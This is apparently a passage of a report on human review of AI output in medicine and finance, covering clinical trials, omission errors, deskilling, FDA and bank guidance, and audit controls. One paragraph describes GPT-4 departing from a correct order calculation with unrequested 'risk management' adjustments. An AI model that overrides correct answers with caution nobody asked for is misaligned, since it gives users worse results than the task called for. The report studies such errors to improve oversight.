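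These clinicians were not used to interviewing patients without giving advice, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the test probably underestimates them. The time saving is also based on comparing separate studies.

The supervising doctor can use the transcript to check whether the note reports the conversation accurately. The transcript also shows which questions AMIE asked, but the doctor has to work out which questions it missed. A sample note in the paper did not mention that the patient might need hospital care, which is a fault under the researchers' own scoring.

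*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a less radical version with real patients in two Chinese hospitals. A chatbot based on an OpenAI model questioned patients for about three and a half minutes before they saw a specialist, who received a report with a suggested diagnosis and tests. Among 2,069 patients, consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for those who had used the chatbot alone and 4.41 minutes for those who had not used it.

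The specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report, which is too little to check it in detail, but they could still question the patient. A program could not reliably tell from their notes which patients had used the chatbot, so there was no sign that the specialists had copied the reports. However, many notes left out the diagnosis or other sections. The trial's main outcomes were visit length and ratings of communication and coordination, which give little evidence of how many errors the specialists caught.

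### Harm from missing advice

Omissions may be the most dangerous errors in AI medical advice. *First, Do NOHARM* (Wu et al., 2025) tested 31 language models on 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Experts had rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much they would help or harm the patient. A model could lose points for leaving out a necessary action as well as for recommending a harmful one.

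The models' advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and omissions accounted for 76.6% of the errors. The best models still gave safer advice than general physicians. These were 2025 models, and the 22.2% rate is for the worst of them, so neither percentage is a good estimate for the leading systems of late 2026.

The share of errors a human reviewer catches depends partly on how many of them are omissions. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of harmful recommendations but only 20% of omissions. If half of all errors are omissions, she catches 40% of errors. If 77% are omissions, she catches only 29%. An assistant like Penda's may help because it checks the doctor's plan for gaps, so the doctor doesn't have to find the gaps in an AI's plan herself.

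### Whether doctors lose their skills

Colonoscopy is a useful place to test whether AI erodes doctors' skills because, as Sánchez notes, it is one of the two areas with the strongest evidence that AI helps. The software marks possible growths on the video while the doctor examines the bowel.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

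Doctors may have come to depend on the marks and searched less carefully without them. But the researchers did not assign the centres to a period with or without AI at random, so something else may have changed. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have found fewer adenomas. The patients may also have differed.

The results with AI make the simple explanation less certain. In the second period, doctors who used the software found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the earlier 28.4%. If the software helps, this lower rate suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed. Or the doctors' own search may have become so much worse that the software only partly made up for it.

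The study did not test individual doctors' skills or check whether detection recovered after a period without AI. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, though long enough to change a habit. The difference matters because a hospital might correct a habit by scheduling regular sessions without AI, while a lost skill would require retraining.

### The FDA's test of independent review

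US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely mainly on the software. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, such as tools used for mammograms and colonoscopies.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* in January 2026. To meet the guidance's condition on human review, a developer should explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it performed in tests. The professional should also be able to see the relevant facts about the patient and which ones are missing.

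Before the revision, software had to offer a list of options to qualify. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions still does not qualify, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice.

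The guidance recognises that time can be short in emergencies, but the same is true in an ordinary clinic. If a specialist in the Chinese trial had spent one minute opening a source, it would have taken about a third of the average consultation. The FDA's condition concerns what the software allows a professional to do, so a tool could satisfy it even if most users never had time to check a source.

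Doctors may need more than extra time and access to the evidence, since those in Chanda's dermatology study often misjudged the cited passages. Explaining how a language model works in general also does little to help a doctor judge its advice about one patient.

A doctor with little time can review a narrow recommendation if its basis is on the same screen. For example, a warning that a drug is unsafe for a patient with poor kidney function could show the latest test result, its date and the relevant line of the guideline. She could check the warning against these in seconds. A full diagnosis and treatment plan would take her longer to review, because she would also have to consider what the plan leaves out. A hospital that relies on her review should measure how long it takes and allow time for it in the appointment.

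## Human review in finance

A financial adviser can check many of an AI tool's figures by recalculating them, which a doctor can rarely do with a diagnosis. It is harder to check whether the advice suits the client. Two clients may have the same age, income and savings, but a share fund that suits one could be a serious mistake for the other if she needs the money for a house next year.

### Why bad advice is slow to come to light

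In Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice*, the finance professor Pawan Jain describes financial advice as a *credence good*, meaning the buyer often can't judge its quality even after using it. He imagines a 63-year-old who asks a chatbot when to claim her US state pension and how to reduce the tax on her savings. The answer is well organised and shows its reasoning, but it ignores her spouse's poor health and recommends converting retirement savings in a way that will raise her Medicare premiums two years later. Jain adds that a mistaken tax decision may not surface until an audit.

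Investment returns are an even worse guide, because chance moves them far more than most errors do. Suppose a mistake in an AI-drafted plan lowers a client's return by an average of one percentage point a year. Market movements also make the yearly gap between her return and the one she should have had vary, with a standard deviation of five points. After *n* years, the standard error of the average gap is 5/√*n* points, so it would take 100 years for the one-point loss to reach twice its standard error, a common test for ruling out chance. Pooling many clients' results helps less than it might seem to, because the same markets move all their portfolios.

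Luck can also hide unsuitable advice. If an adviser puts house buyers' deposits into a share fund with a 70% chance of rising over the year, there is a 70% chance that nearly all the clients will be pleased with her. She therefore has to judge the advice by what she knew when she gave it.

One more fact can reverse an AI model's advice. Danielle Harrison, a financial planner interviewed in Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?*, told a model that her husband was joining her firm and asked how to structure the business. The model confidently recommended an S corporation, which has some tax advantages. Harrison knew enough to keep asking, and after she supplied more information, it recommended an LLC instead. One planner's test can't show how common such reversals are, but other advisers can ask a model which facts would change its answer, then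 confirm those facts with the client.

### A limit that is one year out of date

An error is especially easy to miss when it comes from a rule that was right last year. Consider a hypothetical tax system in which people pay no tax on money they put into a pension, up to an annual limit that includes their employer's payments. The limit was $30,000 last year and is $25,000 this year. A client whose employer pays in $12,000 asks how much she can add tax-free this year. The AI tool subtracts $12,000 from last year's limit and answers $18,000. The method is right, but under this year's limit the answer is $13,000.

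She follows the advice and pays in $5,000 too much. Three years later the tax authority notices and takes back the tax relief on that amount, which at her 40% rate is $2,000. It also charges a 15% penalty, or $300. She would have paid the same $2,000 in tax if she had taken the $5,000 as salary, so it isn't a true loss. But she will also pay 20% tax on the $5,000 when she withdraws it from her pension, which is another $1,000. The error therefore costs her $1,300 in total, ignoring investment growth.

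Now suppose the limit had risen from $25,000 to $30,000 and the tool had again used the old one. The client would pay in $5,000 less than she could. She would take that money as salary and keep $3,000 after tax, whereas the pension would eventually have given her $4,000. She would again lose $1,000, but the tax authority has no reason to write to someone who paid in less than the law allows, so she might never find out.

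Looking up the current limit takes perhaps two minutes, or $10 of the adviser's time. If the check catches 95% of outdated figures and an error costs $1,300, it is worthwhile whenever the tool has more than a 0.8% chance of using the wrong limit. The check is worth even more when the same limit goes into many clients' plans. If 80 clients are in the same position, one check protects them all from an error that would cost them $104,000 in total. A firm can also avoid relying on the model for the figure by keeping a dated table of limits, making someone responsible for updating it each tax year, and using ordinary software to insert the number into the AI's draft.

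### What each control catches

Financial firms had ways of catching mistakes long before language models, but several would miss the outdated limit. A reviewer doing an *independent recalculation* would approve the plan, because $30,000 minus $12,000 is $18,000. Recalculation catches errors made in working from correct inputs.

CUHK Business School's *Does smarter AI generate more human errors?* describes one such error. GPT-4 had to decide how much stock to order before demand was known. It would calculate the best quantity correctly, then change it with "risk management" adjustments, even in a version of the task where every order was certain to make a profit. A reviewer who recalculated the order would see that it didn't match the formula. GPT-4 is an old model, and Chen Zhi, who worked on the study, says that newer models still show biases but often for different reasons.

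*Reconciliation* means comparing each figure with its source document. The client's payslips would confirm the employer's $12,000, so a reviewer who checked only those would also miss the error. To catch it, she has to check the limit against the tax authority's page for the current year. Reconciliation works best on company analysis. Most of the false claims in the memos studied by Luo and colleagues were wrong values, which reconciliation would expose. Recalculation would catch the memos' miscalculated growth rates.

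Auditors check accounts in two directions. *Vouching* starts from the finished account and looks for evidence behind each figure, which exposes false entries. *Tracing* starts from the source documents and follows each important item into the account, which exposes omissions. A reviewer who only vouches an AI memo will not notice a lawsuit that the filing reports but the memo leaves out. Tracing would catch that omission, as well as a false claim in the memo that the company did not disclose a figure.

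The value of a second person's approval depends on what that person examines. An approver who reads only the finished pension plan can miss an outdated limit, because the subtraction is correct and she may remember last year's limit herself. She is more useful for judging whether the plan suits the client, provided she knows the client or reads the client's file.

Solon and McBurney report that King's College London researchers interviewed managers and partners at 11 professional service firms. Many described a "20-60-20 rule", in which people do the first and last 20% of a task and AI does the middle 60%. AI is likely to make many of its almost-right errors in that middle part, where it looks up and copies figures, and people can catch them only if the last 20% includes checking the work against the sources. The firms also said that senior partners were using AI for work that junior staff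 used to do. This may make approval less reliable in the long run, because approvers learn to recognize mistakes partly by preparing such work themselves.

*Validation* tests a tool before staff rely on it. It would reveal the outdated limit if the firm rewrote the test questions each year to use the current rules. It can't find an isolated wrong figure in a memo.

A *record of the basis for advice* limits the damage from an error, though it won't stop a client from acting on one. If the record includes the limit, its source, the date and the model version, the firm can find every affected client once someone discovers the mistake. The record also helps a later reviewer judge whether a poor outcome came from bad advice or bad luck.

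| Control | Wrong figure copied from a filing | Miscalculated growth rate | Last year's limit | Missing fact about the client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculation | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Reconciliation | Caught | Missed, if only the inputs are compared | Caught only against the current rule | Caught only if the fact is on file |
| Second person approves | Caught only if she opens the filing | Caught only if she recalculates | Caught only if she knows the new limit | Often caught if she knows the client |
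| Validation before use | Shows how often it happens | Shows how often it happens | Caught if the tests are up to date | Caught only if test cases leave facts out |
| Record of the basis | Helps to trace it later | Helps to trace it later | Shows which clients it affected | Shows what the adviser knew |

### What studies in finance have measured

Luo and colleagues tested how accurately AI agents report what company filings contain, so the right answer was in a document the model had been given. Tax and pension advice also requires finding the current rule and knowing the client's circumstances, so the model's error rate there could be quite different.

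Taha Choukhmane of the MIT Sloan School of Management co-authored a study of personal financial advice from AI, which was unpublished when Michigan Public described it. The researchers had 1,000 adults write prompts asking an AI model for advice, then simulated how their finances would develop over a lifetime if they followed it. Overall, following the advice would have left them with more savings.

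The advice was weaker in complicated situations. After a job loss, the model recommended spending cuts that the researchers considered too harsh, and it did not suggest using emergency savings. They also thought it rebalanced portfolios poorly and suggested riskier moves to men than to women. A simulation removes much of the noise in real returns, but its results depend on the researchers' assumptions. The researchers also compared people who followed the advice with people who did not, so the results can't show whether a human adviser would have helped more.

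Experiments on professionals have found too little reliance on AI as well as too much. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) studied auditors evaluating a complex estimate made by a company's management, such as the share of a bank's loans that borrowers will not repay. The auditors received evidence that contradicted management's figure. The researchers varied the source of this evidence, as described in an earlier draft, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*. Auditors discounted the evidence more heavily when they believed it came from an AI system than from a human specialist.

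At a hypothetical bank, management expects loan losses of $10 million, but contradictory evidence points to $14 million. An auditor who moves halfway towards the higher figure when it comes from a specialist asks management to raise its estimate by $2 million. If she moves only a quarter of the way when it comes from AI, she asks for $1 million. If $14 million is right, the accounts then understate the losses by $3 million instead of $2 million. The Wisconsin School of Business points out that AI, unlike an employee, has no motive to report optimistic figures, which is a reason for auditors to take its contradictory evidence seriously.

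The radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues also gave AI predictions too little weight. But the auditors' extra caution was a mistake only if the AI was about as reliable as the human specialist. The experiment shows that the source affected their judgement, but not how much weight they should have given the evidence. *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) suggests that auditors use the source as a shortcut, particularly when they are not thinking hard about the evidence.

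How an AI system is described also affects how much professionals rely on it. *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, by Ulla and Commerford, reports two experiments on how accounting professionals respond to an algorithm's ability to adapt and to uncertainty in what they are measuring. In the first, auditors were more willing to rely on advice from algorithms that learn. Based on these findings, Gies College of Business (2025) advises firms to be open about an AI system's adaptability, uncertainty and oversight. However, an ability to learn is weak evidence that a particular estimate is right, and a system that keeps changing may no longer behave as it did when the firm validated it.

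The evidence on human review is thinner in finance than in law or medicine. The Kenyan and Swedish medical trials followed real patients, and court decisions document lawyers' errors in real filings. The auditing experiments used constructed cases and measured how much people relied on advice, whereas Biro and Qazi planted errors and measured the effect on doctors' work. Auditors also have a professional duty to be sceptical, so a financial adviser who asks for an AI draft because she is short of time may accept more of its errors than an auditor would.

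### What US regulators expect

US regulators have mostly applied existing rules to generative AI. FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms, released its 2026 oversight report on 9 December 2025 (Debevoise, *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report*, 2025). Its AI section, *GenAI*, states that the rules on supervision, communications, record-keeping and fair dealing apply to AI as they do to any other tool.

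FINRA suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, record which model version they used and when, and have people regularly check the outputs for errors. It also lists outdated training data as a risk. A firm that kept these records could find the pension plans that used last year's limit. But FINRA presents these measures as things to consider, and its *Emerging Trend in GenAI* states that its observations on AI agents create no new requirements.

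The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examines investment advisers. Its priorities for fiscal year 2027, announced on 23 October (SEC, 2026), include advisers' fiduciary obligations, investment recommendations and compliance programmes. An adviser who passes on an AI tool's recommendation should therefore expect questions about whether that advice served the client.

The SEC's exam priorities also cover AI, which a September executive order tells federal agencies to call "super intelligence". Hunter (2026), in *Six Takeaways From the SEC’s 2027 Exam Priorities*, reports that the emphasis has moved from what firms claim about their AI to how they protect themselves against threats such as deepfakes. Neither topic directly concerns wrong answers in client advice.

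Banks have more detailed guidance on testing models, but it excludes the newest models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced guidance from 2011. Under the new guidance, banks generally validate a model before first using it, compare its outputs with real outcomes and keep monitoring it. They also subject it to "effective challenge" by independent experts with enough influence to change it. The definition of effective challenge doesn't mention the time these experts need.

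The guidance is not enforceable, and it does not cover generative AI, AI agents, simple arithmetic or rule-based software. It would therefore not apply to the pension calculation, whether a language model or a spreadsheet produced it. Banks still have to choose suitable controls for the excluded tools under their general risk management. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), its notice of the change, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency said the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

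State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, now have their own material for examining AI. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

The OCC, which supervises national banks, partly filled the federal gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners that is mainly about generative AI and agents. It distinguishes between a person who approves each output before use and one who monitors the system and can step in. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework sets no new expectations for banks but suggests that they monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

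Under the framework, controls can become stricter as the possible consequences grow, regardless of how advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, a tool that pays $18,000 into the client's pension by itself needs closer control than one that drafts a letter recommending the payment, because an adviser can still look up the limit before sending the letter.
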